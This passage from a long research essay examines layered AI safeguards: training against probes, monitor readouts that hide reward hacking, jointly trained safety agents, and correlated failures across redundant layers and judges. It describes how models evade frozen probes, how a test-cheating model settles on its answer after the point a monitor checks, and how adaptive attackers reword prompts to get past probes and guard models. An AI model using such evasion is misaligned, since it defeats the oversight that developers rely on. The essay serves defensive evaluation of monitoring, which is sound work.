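Whether training removes harm or only hides it can depend on whether the monitor changes along with the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its trained refusals removed, both of which comply with most harmful requests. The researchers fitted probes to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations, then trained the model to lower the probes' scores on its own answers, with a second loss term to keep its behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

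In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept the probes frozen. In another, they refitted the probes after every training step, using the same labelled texts but the current model's activations. They tried a single linear probe, which separates harmful from harmless activations with one flat boundary, and a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a text if any of the 16 does. The table gives the models' average harmfulness on 40 new requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

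| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The models evaded the frozen probes and continued to give harmful answers even though the training loss fell to zero. With the single probe, the activations for harmful and harmless texts had shifted together to the side that the probe classified as safe. The two kinds of text were still easy to tell apart, but the probe's boundary was in the wrong place. An updated probe follows such shifts. The direction it measured turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the model couldn't evade it just by moving all its activations the same way.

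The models got these low scores without learning to refuse well. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses. More often, they changed the subject, gave instructions that were useless in practice, or produced broken text. Broken text was especially common with Mistral. Results were better for honesty. Training Qwen3-14B against updated probes for dishonesty raised its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63–0.75, depending on the probes, and its answers stayed coherent.

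The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models to see whether harm was still detectable. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 if the probe were guessing. For harmfulness, this chance was 0.88 to 0.89 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards. For dishonesty, it stayed at about 0.99. Contrary to a common objection, training against a probe therefore doesn't have to ruin the model's activations for later probes.

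This is good news for monitoring in general, but it doesn't show that the new probes would provide backup. The researchers tested them on texts from datasets and on answers that the original models had written, not on the harmful answers that the trained models still gave. The monitor in the example with 100 harmful outputs would pass the same kind of test, because it would still catch 90 of the original 100, even though it catches none of the 10 that the model still produces.

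The new probes may also respond partly to a text's topic. One gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe that a trained model had written in reply to a dangerous request. To measure how well monitors back up a trained model, researchers would need to run several monitors, including some not used in the training, on the harmful answers the model still gives.

### When the monitor reads zero

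A developer who sees a monitor's alerts drop to zero can't tell from this alone whether training has removed the harm or hidden it. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) produced both low and high rates of bad behaviour with the same monitor reading. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short programs and rewarded it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer the test expected. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests to check which programs worked.

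The main monitor estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, since a cheating answer is available immediately. It cut the reasoning short, had the model answer at once, and checked whether that answer matched the program the model eventually wrote. The training penalized attempts in which the model settled earlier than in its other attempts at the same problem. One version cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it once, a quarter of the way through. Before the training, both versions had distinguished cheating from honest programs moderately well.

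Zhou and Tao trained the model three times with each version, changing only the random seed. The median monitor score ended at zero in all six runs, but 9% to 16% of the programs cheated in three runs and 88% to 94% cheated in the other three. In the runs with more cheating, the model typically began with generic planning text and settled on the same kind of answer later, after the part the monitor checked. The average score was also a poor guide to cheating, since with the single-cut monitor it was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

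A third monitor, a probe, failed for a simpler reason. It had worked when Zhou and Tao tested it at the end of the program, but during training the software read it at a later point in the text, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. The model cheated in more than 95% of its programs in all three runs. It hadn't learned to evade the probe, since the probe never gave a useful signal to learn from. A developer looking only at the low scores might still have thought the training had succeeded.

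The experiment is limited as evidence about safeguards because it concerns cheating on programming tests, and three runs for each monitor are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs. The penalty also made a reading of zero easy to reach, because it only compared the model's attempts with each other. But a few runs are enough to show that the same reading can accompany very different behaviour, and only the hidden tests revealed the difference here. For a safeguard stack, human reviewers or a separate judge that had no role in the training would serve the same purpose as the hidden tests.

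### Keeping a detector out of training

A developer can also leave a detector out of training and use it only as a final check. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post, argues from an invented example that this is much safer than training with it. Suppose 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, meaning they behave as intended, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of those left are aligned.

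Now suppose the developer trains every model to pass the test, and a small change is enough to make any misaligned model pass. All 1,000 models then pass, but probably still only about 10% are aligned. The post acknowledges that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training would go rather than a mathematical result. The figure also depends on the test being easy to fool. The frozen probes were easy to fool, but training against the updated ones greatly reduced harmful behaviour, so the post's conclusion that training against a detector is "doomed" seems too strong.

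*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some signals are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it, and that those held-out signals determine how well a developer can measure alignment later. The same reasoning applies to the monitors in a stack.

However, keeping a detector for the final check doesn't preserve it as a backup. The 90 misaligned models that survive are the ones the detector missed. If the developer deploys one of them and uses the same detector to monitor it, the detector will probably miss the misalignment again. This is the selection effect from the earlier example, but it comes from discarding models instead of retraining them. A developer who wants a working backup after the final check needs another detector that wasn't used in training or in the final check.

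### Two agents trained to work together

Some researchers deliberately train safety layers together. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy, the conversation agent, answers the user. The other, the feedback agent, judges whether the answer is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. If it finds either problem, it writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer.

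The conversation agent gets a reward of 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. The main reward for the feedback agent is the improvement that its advice produces:

improvement = reward for the revised answer − reward for the first answer

The improvement is 1 if the first answer was unsafe and the revised one is good, and −1 if the advice turns a good answer into a bad one. The feedback agent gets credit for an improvement only if it also judged the first answer correctly.

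As these rewards improve the conversation agent, fewer of its first answers need correcting, so the feedback agent gets fewer examples of what it is supposed to catch. Zhang and colleagues ran into this shortage late in training. They solved it by training the feedback agent first, while the conversation agent was frozen and still made many mistakes, and then training both. The table gives average results on three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts.

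| System | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same model with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Feedback agent trained, conversation agent frozen | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both agents trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The jointly trained pair did better on both measures than the stack of a separately trained model and guard. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because Llama Guard replaces a suspicious answer with a refusal, while the feedback agent has it rewritten. Compared with the row where the conversation agent was frozen, which is a closer match, training both agents roughly halved the needless refusals and lowered the attack rate a little. Part of that gain may come from training the conversation agent at all, rather than from training it jointly.

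The method also combines joint training with rewards for individual performance. Part of the conversation agent's training rewards the answers it gives before any feedback, so it has an incentive to do well alone. The condition that the feedback agent must judge correctly gives that agent a similar incentive. When Zhang and colleagues removed every reward for correct judgements, the feedback agent's advice remained useful but its judgements became less accurate. Rewarding some individual performance had preserved a skill that the combined result didn't require, much as a small individual loss did in ensembles.

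In their main results, Zhang and colleagues don't test how well either trained agent resists attacks alone. They tested the conversation agent by itself only on general abilities such as following instructions. The feedback agent correctly judged 70% of answers to one set of attacks and 61% of answers to one set of harmless prompts, about the same as before the joint stage. During training, revised answers still received noticeably more reward than first answers, so the feedback was still helping, but this doesn't show whether the conversation agent had come to depend on it. The main results leave out the attack rate for the jointly trained agent's first answers, which could be compared with the 12.2% for the model trained alone.

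The paper overstates the protection when it argues that an attacker has to get past both agents. The feedback agent can't block anything, because the conversation agent writes the final answer. If an attack leads the conversation agent to ignore the advice, a correct warning makes no difference. Under the process-safety rules described earlier, the feedback agent would be an alarm without a shutoff mechanism.

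A feedback agent trained this way may also be hard to reuse. Zhang and colleagues say theirs is adapted to one conversation agent, and they leave a version that works with other models to future work. A developer who replaced the conversation model would therefore have to test the pair again, even if the feedback agent stayed the same.

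## Why separately trained layers still miss the same cases

Two layers trained with different losses, labels and text can still miss the same requests, because some requests are hard for every detector of a given kind. A per-layer objective doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't reward layers for missing different requests. Software engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical programs reliable by having several people write separate versions of each one.

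### The variance of case difficulty

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, a handful of ordinary programs should make a very reliable system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others.

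For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. For safeguards, θ is the difficulty of a case, or the chance that a layer of a given kind misses it. The average of θ over all harmful requests is the miss rate of a typical layer.

Suppose a developer builds two layers of the same kind separately. On any one request, the chance that both miss is θ × θ, since neither layer influenced the other. The joint miss rate is therefore the average of θ² over all requests. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

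joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the multiplication argument predicts. The second is zero if every request is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So, on average, separately built layers of the same kind miss the same requests more often than the multiplication argument predicts.

Separately trained layers can miss many of the same requests because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 are hard and each layer misses them with probability 0.91, while the other 900 are easy and each layer misses them with probability 0.01. On average, a layer misses 91 hard requests and 9 easy ones, a miss rate of 10%. Two layers both miss a hard request with probability 0.91², or 0.83, so about 83 hard requests and almost no easy ones get past both. The joint miss rate is therefore 8.3%, compared with 1% if the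 misses were independent across all requests. The layers don't affect each other, but a request that one misses is probably hard, so the other will probably miss it too.

Adding more layers of the same kind reduces misses only slowly. With ten layers, about 39 of the 1,000 requests would still get past all of them, whereas multiplying the layers' miss rates would give one in ten billion. An attacker who can tell which requests are hard succeeds more often, because 83% of those get past two layers.

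Layers can fail together even when their average miss rate is low, because θ varies across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with an invented population of programs that fail, on average, on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs. But in their example most inputs cause no failures and a few cause up to a tenth of the programs to fail, so it takes 17 programs to reach the same reliability.

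By the same formula, improving each layer may not improve the stack. If further training removed every miss on the easy requests, each layer's miss rate would fall from 10% to 9.1%, but the joint miss rate would stay at 8.3%. A per-layer loss would fall even though the stack would gain almost nothing.

However, the formula describes the average over many pairs. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs can, by chance, fail on entirely different inputs. A developer has only one stack, so they still have to measure it.

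### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

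The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

The overlap appeared even when the students had different teachers. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been unrelated, the two programs would probably not have failed on even one of the same cases.

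Adding a second program still prevented about 98% of failures. By the paper's counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while an average pair with one program from each university failed together on about 11. That is roughly 30 times the 0.4 predicted by the multiplication argument, which assumes that the programs fail independently.

Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs.

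They suggest that some parts of a problem lead many people into the same error. They also suggest that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. To keep a shared set of tests from having this effect, they gave each program a different set of 200 tests. Tuning two safeguards on the same benchmark creates the same problem, because the cases both still miss will tend to be ones the benchmark doesn't contain.

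The experiment covered one fairly small program, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts.

### Layers built by different methods

All 27 students wrote in the same language, and Eckhardt and Lee's model likewise draws every version from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that programmers develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for every case. If layer A comes from one method and layer B from another, the chance that both miss a given request is θA × θB, and averaging over all requests gives:

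joint miss rate = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same requests tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if requests that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance brings the joint miss rate below the product of the two layers' individual miss rates, which a variance can't do because it is never negative. In the table, 100 of the 1,000 requests are hard for each method, and the values of θ are the same as before, so each layer alone always misses 10%.

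| Hard requests that the two methods share | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| all 100 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 4.2% |
| 10 (unrelated) | 1.0% |
| none | 0.2% |

If one layer is trained with method A and the other with method B, their expected joint miss rate can't exceed the average of the rates for two A layers and two B layers, because 2 × θA × θB is never more than θA² + θB². But it can be higher than the rate for two layers of the better method, so a developer who replaces a strong second layer with a weak but different one may lose protection.

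The weaker layer may also be the better choice. If B missed 20% of requests, twice as many as A, but its misses were unrelated to A's, the pair would miss 2%, compared with 8.3% for two A layers.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

It isn't always obvious whether two methods are different in this sense. Dung and Mai tried to settle the question by argument for methods of aligning the model itself. They judged whether each of seven techniques would fail under each of seven conditions. For example, models might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or checking an answer might be no easier than producing it.

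Dung and Mai judge that learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. They judge that learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a capable model on a less capable supervisor's labels, are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. They attribute the overlap to the fact that all three techniques fine-tune a pretrained model on some form of feedback.

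Other combinations seem to share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the activations that correspond to a concept, such as honesty, and adjusts them. According to Dung and Mai, these two techniques share only one of the seven weaknesses, which is that a model may generalise from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

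Two of the techniques, learning from human feedback and representation engineering, have rough counterparts in a safeguard stack. Refusal training usually relies on feedback, and a probe reads activations as representation engineering does, although it doesn't change them. The two techniques share two weaknesses in the comparison, early deception and dangerous generalisation, so a probe may complement refusal training fairly well against the other conditions.

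Dung and Mai describe this conceptual analysis as exploratory, and it contains no measured failure rates. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same requests. Some conditions, such as a company's unwillingness to pay for a safer method, don't concern requests. The comparison can help identify pairs worth testing, but it can't replace a count of shared misses.

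### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines whether language models from different companies fail independently. It tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, every model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

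The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9, the result is 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the panel was less accurate than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost because its judges were not independent.

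This formula measures the value of a panel that votes, but a safeguard stack often blocks when any one layer raises an alarm. Such a stack fails only when every judge is wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. By the count of equivalent layers introduced earlier, the nine judges are worth about 2.6 independent layers, so they do poorly on this measure too.

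These judges compared sentences rather than detecting harm, and they were wrong much more often than a usable guard model should be. People also disagree about many of the items. Still, the effective number of votes was between 2.0 and 2.5 on all three datasets and on a fourth task in which the models chose the better of two responses, so the same dependence might appear when language models judge harm.

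### A rule layer adds more than another judge

Yang's study of gates for AI agents tests this on dangerous actions such as deleting a database or leaking a password. It compares a rule layer, which consists of 174 handwritten text patterns, with four general-purpose language models that act as judges. Each judge reads the proposed action and decides whether to block it. Three of the judges come from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

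On 560 dangerous actions, the rule layer missed 13.4% and two of the judges missed 10.5% each. The pairs behaved very differently:

| Pair | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

These figures count a referral to a human as a catch. Under the stricter count, which treats referrals as misses, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rule layer paired with one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang later added a model from DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges were equivalent to only about 1.3 independent layers.

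Yang also took each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted how many of its misses an extra layer would catch, again treating referrals as misses. Across the four stacks, the rule layer caught 86 misses and the fourth judge caught 22. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, caught nine.

The cloud-service rule pack described earlier helped the rule layer catch more actions, but none that these stacks had missed. Yang found that nearly all of the newly caught actions came from one of the three test collections, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. These cases were easy for the judges, so the improvement resembles the training that removes misses only on easy requests. On that collection, the pack even made the rule layer look more dependent on the judges, because it removed misses that the judges didn't share,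 so shared misses made up a larger fraction of those left.

The rule layer's apparent independence has limits. On the collection that included cloud services, which the original rules weren't written for, the layer missed 53% of dangerous actions. Even if its misses were fully independent of its partner's, it would let through about half of what the partner missed. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and in pairs that included the rule layer, the two layers' misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

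Yang also formally tested whether the rule layer and the judges fail independently. The test detected no correlation, but there could still be one too small for it to detect. The 7 joint misses in 560 also come from a fixed collection of actions, and no one tried to evade the gates. An attacker who knew the rules and had access to the judge could look for more actions like those seven.

### Seven safeguards under attack

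Alotaibi and Ahmed used an adaptive attacker, a program that is told which safeguard it faces and searches for prompts that get past it. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B from the same year. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

They measured all three quantities distinguished in the first section: overlap in the goals an attacker achieves, overlap in the prompts that get through, and the success of an attack on the whole stack.

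To measure how often the safeguards failed on the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each one separately with the same 100 harmful requests and noted which eventually got a harmful answer. Leaving out the guard model, which stopped nearly everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't by themselves show a serious shared weakness, because repeated attacks on the unprotected model gave similar results. Any two of those runs had an average correlation of 0.620, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, well within the variation between runs.

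Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard was present. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of it. On Llama 2, difficulty accounted for 34%. The attack rarely succeeded on that model, and the correlation between repeat runs varied too widely, from 0.17 to 0.50, to be a useful baseline.

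For the second measurement, the researchers collected 800 prompts from their attacks and ran every safeguard on all of them. Two of the safeguards in the table change how the model answers and never block a prompt outright.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked (of 800) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 73.5% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 0 | 73.5% |
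| Filter for unusual tokens | 7 | 72.8% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 30 | 71.1% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | works differently | 71.3% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | works differently | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% |

The text filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither did anything, so the correlation isn't evidence of a shared blind spot. Each also had a correlation of 1 with having no safeguard at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison. The guard model had very low correlations with the others, but it left too few misses to compare, so this isn't good evidence of independence.

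Some of these safeguards work well when nobody is trying to evade them. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the prompts that the attacker had adapted to it. An attacker can therefore turn a request that is easy to block into a hard one by rewording it.

The third measurement was how often an attack got past the combined safeguards. The attack succeeded on 2.3% of requests against all seven safeguards and 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57.3%, and the best of them alone let through 64.7%.

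Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted a 47.3% attack success rate for the six-layer stack. They counted the requests that had succeeded in all six separate attacks instead of multiplying the layers' miss rates, so the prediction already included the overlap between layers. They attribute the 10 percentage points above that prediction to interactions between the safeguards, and conclude that developers shouldn't estimate a stack's protection from tests of its parts.

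The conclusion is sound, but chance in the attacker's search probably explains much of the gap. A search sometimes fails on a request that would succeed in another run, and the prediction leaves out any request that fails in even one of the six attacks. By the identity from the first section, two runs against the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. A safeguard that does nothing would therefore appear to add 7 points of protection under this method. One of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combined the two text filters, which blocked almost none of the prompts, and it also exceeded its prediction by about 7 points.

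Interactions between safeguards are much clearer on harmless prompts, which involve no search. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

The results also depend on the attacker's search method. A second method, with about a thirtieth of the computing budget, got harmful answers past the guard model on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the first. It did worse than the first against every other safeguard. A developer who had tested with only the first method would have greatly overestimated how well the strongest layer worked.

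### How much of the overlap difficulty explains

The studies seem to disagree about how much difficulty explains. It explains 71% of the correlation between safeguards on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2. Yang estimates that it explains 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the pair of judges. Kohli finds that it explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

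Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures difficulty. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty explains all the expected overlap by definition, because θ is the chance that a layer of that kind misses the case. Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers use substitutes. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the attacker's success against the unprotected model. Yang uses the share of other layers that miss the same action. Yang's estimate changes considerably when those layers include the rule layer.

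Kohli sorts the sentence pairs into three levels by how much people disagreed about them. This measures difficulty for people, but a pair that is easy for people can be hard for every language model on the panel. When all nine judges were wrong, for example, about half of their mistakes were to report a contradiction where people saw none.

If two layers miss the same cases more often than the measured difficulty of those cases explains, that doesn't prove the layers share a specific flaw, because the measure of difficulty may be poor. How hard a request seems to a human reviewer may also not predict well whether it will get past a stack of language models.

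### What a different training objective might change

Neither of the two studies of safeguard stacks varied the training objective. Yang used handwritten rules and general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a ready-made guard model and probes trained separately from it. The studies show that building layers separately doesn't ensure that they miss different cases, but not whether joint training would have reduced the overlap.

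Joint training could in principle reduce the misses that two layers share, because it rewards a layer for catching what the other one misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 100 of them hard, joint training might make layer B better at the hard requests but worse at the easy ones. If B then missed half of the hard requests and a fifth of the easy ones, and layer A were unchanged, the pair would miss about 47 requests instead of 83. But B by itself would miss 230, compared with 100 when it was trained alone, so the stack would be safer while both layers worked and much weaker if A went offline.

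## What makes layers miss different cases

Instead of using a purely joint loss, a developer who wants layers to overlap less but still work alone can keep each layer's own loss and add a reward for disagreeing with the others. Alternatively, the developer can train the layers separately but give them different evidence or build them by different methods.

### Rewarding disagreement

The classic way to reward disagreement is negative correlation learning, which *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) credits to Liu and Yao. It trains all the members of an ensemble at once and adds a penalty to each member's loss. As *Stochastic Configuration Networks Ensemble for Large-Scale Data Analytics* (2017) writes it, the penalty for member m is its distance from the ensemble's average, multiplied by the sum of the other members' distances. Distances from an average always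 add up to zero, so the others' sum is minus m's own distance. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for member m is therefore:

(fₘ − y)² − λ(fₘ − f̄)²

The number λ sets the strength of the reward, and λ = 0 gives ordinary separate training. Averaged over the members, this loss equals the blended loss from the ensemble experiments with λ in place of β, so λ must stay below 1.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and one member is stuck at 14. Trained alone, the second member would answer 10, and the average would be 12. With λ = 0.5, the second member settles at about 8.7, and the average falls to 11.3. The ensemble improves because the second member has learned an error that partly cancels the first member's.

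*Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* reports that the method has sometimes clearly outperformed older ensemble methods at predicting numbers. But safeguards are classifiers, and rewarding disagreement has worked much less well for classifiers.

### Why accurate classifiers get worse

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of classifiers, using four measures of disagreement that they could reward or penalize. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%.

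Three ResNet-18s trained without the reward classified 71.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.1% with a reward equivalent to β = 0.5 and to 70.2% at β = 0.9. Penalizing disagreement instead left about three quarters of the large-network ensembles at least as good as before.

Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are usually both right and confident. Suppose four classifiers each give the right answer a probability of 0.99. A probability can't exceed 1, so they can disagree noticeably only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. If one drops to 0.59, the average falls to 0.89, and the other three can raise it to no more than 0.90. Networks that predict numbers have no such ceiling, so their errors can cancel. Consistent with this, they found that large networks predicting numbers could benefit from the reward, and that classifiers trained with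 a loss that discourages extreme confidence suffered less.

The reward can do harm because it also separates the members on cases they would otherwise get right. The researchers examined the test images on which it had increased disagreement most, and found that an ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly. Limiting the disagreement to errors would require knowing in advance where the errors were.

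Training layers to disagree can seriously weaken backup. Layers A and B from the first section catch the same 840 of 1,000 harmful requests and miss the same 40. Training can increase their disagreement by teaching one layer to catch some of the 40 or by making one layer miss some of the 840. There are far more requests in the second group, and each one that a layer learns to miss will get through if the other layer fails. If the stack blocks on any alarm, you can't detect this loss from its miss rate, because the other layer still catches the request.

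### Diversity as a defence against attacks

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to fool them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trained ensembles of three networks with a diversity term and reported that the term made them significantly more robust to such examples.

The gains disappeared in stronger tests. In experiments for *DVERGE* (2020), the accuracy of a three-network ensemble of this kind fell from 92.8% on ordinary pictures to 9.3% under a weak attack and 0.4% under a somewhat stronger one. *DVERGE*'s own method did better, but its accuracy also fell to about zero under the strongest attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined ensembles built by both methods and by a third, and found that none of the individual networks was robust.

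These methods aim to stop an attack on one member of an ensemble from also fooling the others. An attacker can instead search for a single change that fools every member, which is easier when each member is weak. Rewording a prompt is different from altering pixels, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast a language safeguard would fail, but they are another reason to test a stack of safeguards by attacking all of it at once.

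### Different data and training objectives

Building layers differently can reduce the overlap in what they miss, even without rewarding them for disagreeing. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) paired a standard image classifier with others that differed from it by increasing degrees. The smallest difference was a new set of random starting weights, followed in order by different training settings, a different architecture, a different training objective and a different dataset. The main comparison included only models with 74–78% accuracy, so weak models making random errors can't explain the results.

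The share of images that only one of the two models got right was lowest when the models differed only in their starting weights, and highest when they differed in both objective and dataset. The standard classifier was 76.5% accurate and its most different partner 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. The models also specialised, with one trained on separately collected data doing better on human-made objects and the standard classifier doing better on nature.

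Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from separately trained networks. When members were equally good, ensembles that mixed designs did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. Choosing stronger members helped much more, even though strong networks tend to make nearly identical predictions. But they measured average performance, and a backup layer matters most on the few cases the main layer misses. A developer might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker second layer if it catches more of those cases.

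### Reading activations instead of text

All these image classifiers received the same pictures. Safeguards can differ more, because a probe reads the protected model's activations while a guard model reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this helps, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. They compared a probe, a small text classifier and an extra-small one about a third of its size. They combined these in pairs, using a weighted average of their scores, and set every system to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

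The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores also correlated less with the small classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three learned from the same distribution of examples.

The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which inflates every pair's performance. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. More importantly, the probe was a better detector than the extra-small classifier, so the small classifier may have gained more from the probe just because the probe was stronger. The probe also read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the small classifier came from Claude Haiku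 4.5, so the two differed in their underlying model as well as their evidence. Finally, the correlation is between scores, and two detectors can rank attacks differently but still miss many of the same ones.

Google DeepMind's results show in more detail how the two kinds of layer differ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models instructed to look for requests for help with hacking. The table gives the miss rates of the paper's selected probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

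| Kind of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that a language model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither layer is better in every category. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped. The table doesn't show how many attacks of each kind both layers missed. Their rates on direct requests are identical, but they could have missed the same requests or entirely different ones.

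The pattern recurs in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). In long sessions with AI agents, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. They set both to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. On isolated requests, three text classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. Alfano and colleagues didn't test a combination. They trained the probe on about a million labelled passages, whereas the text classifiers were general-purpose models following instructions, so training may account for part of the probe's lead.

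### Removing knowledge and blocking its use

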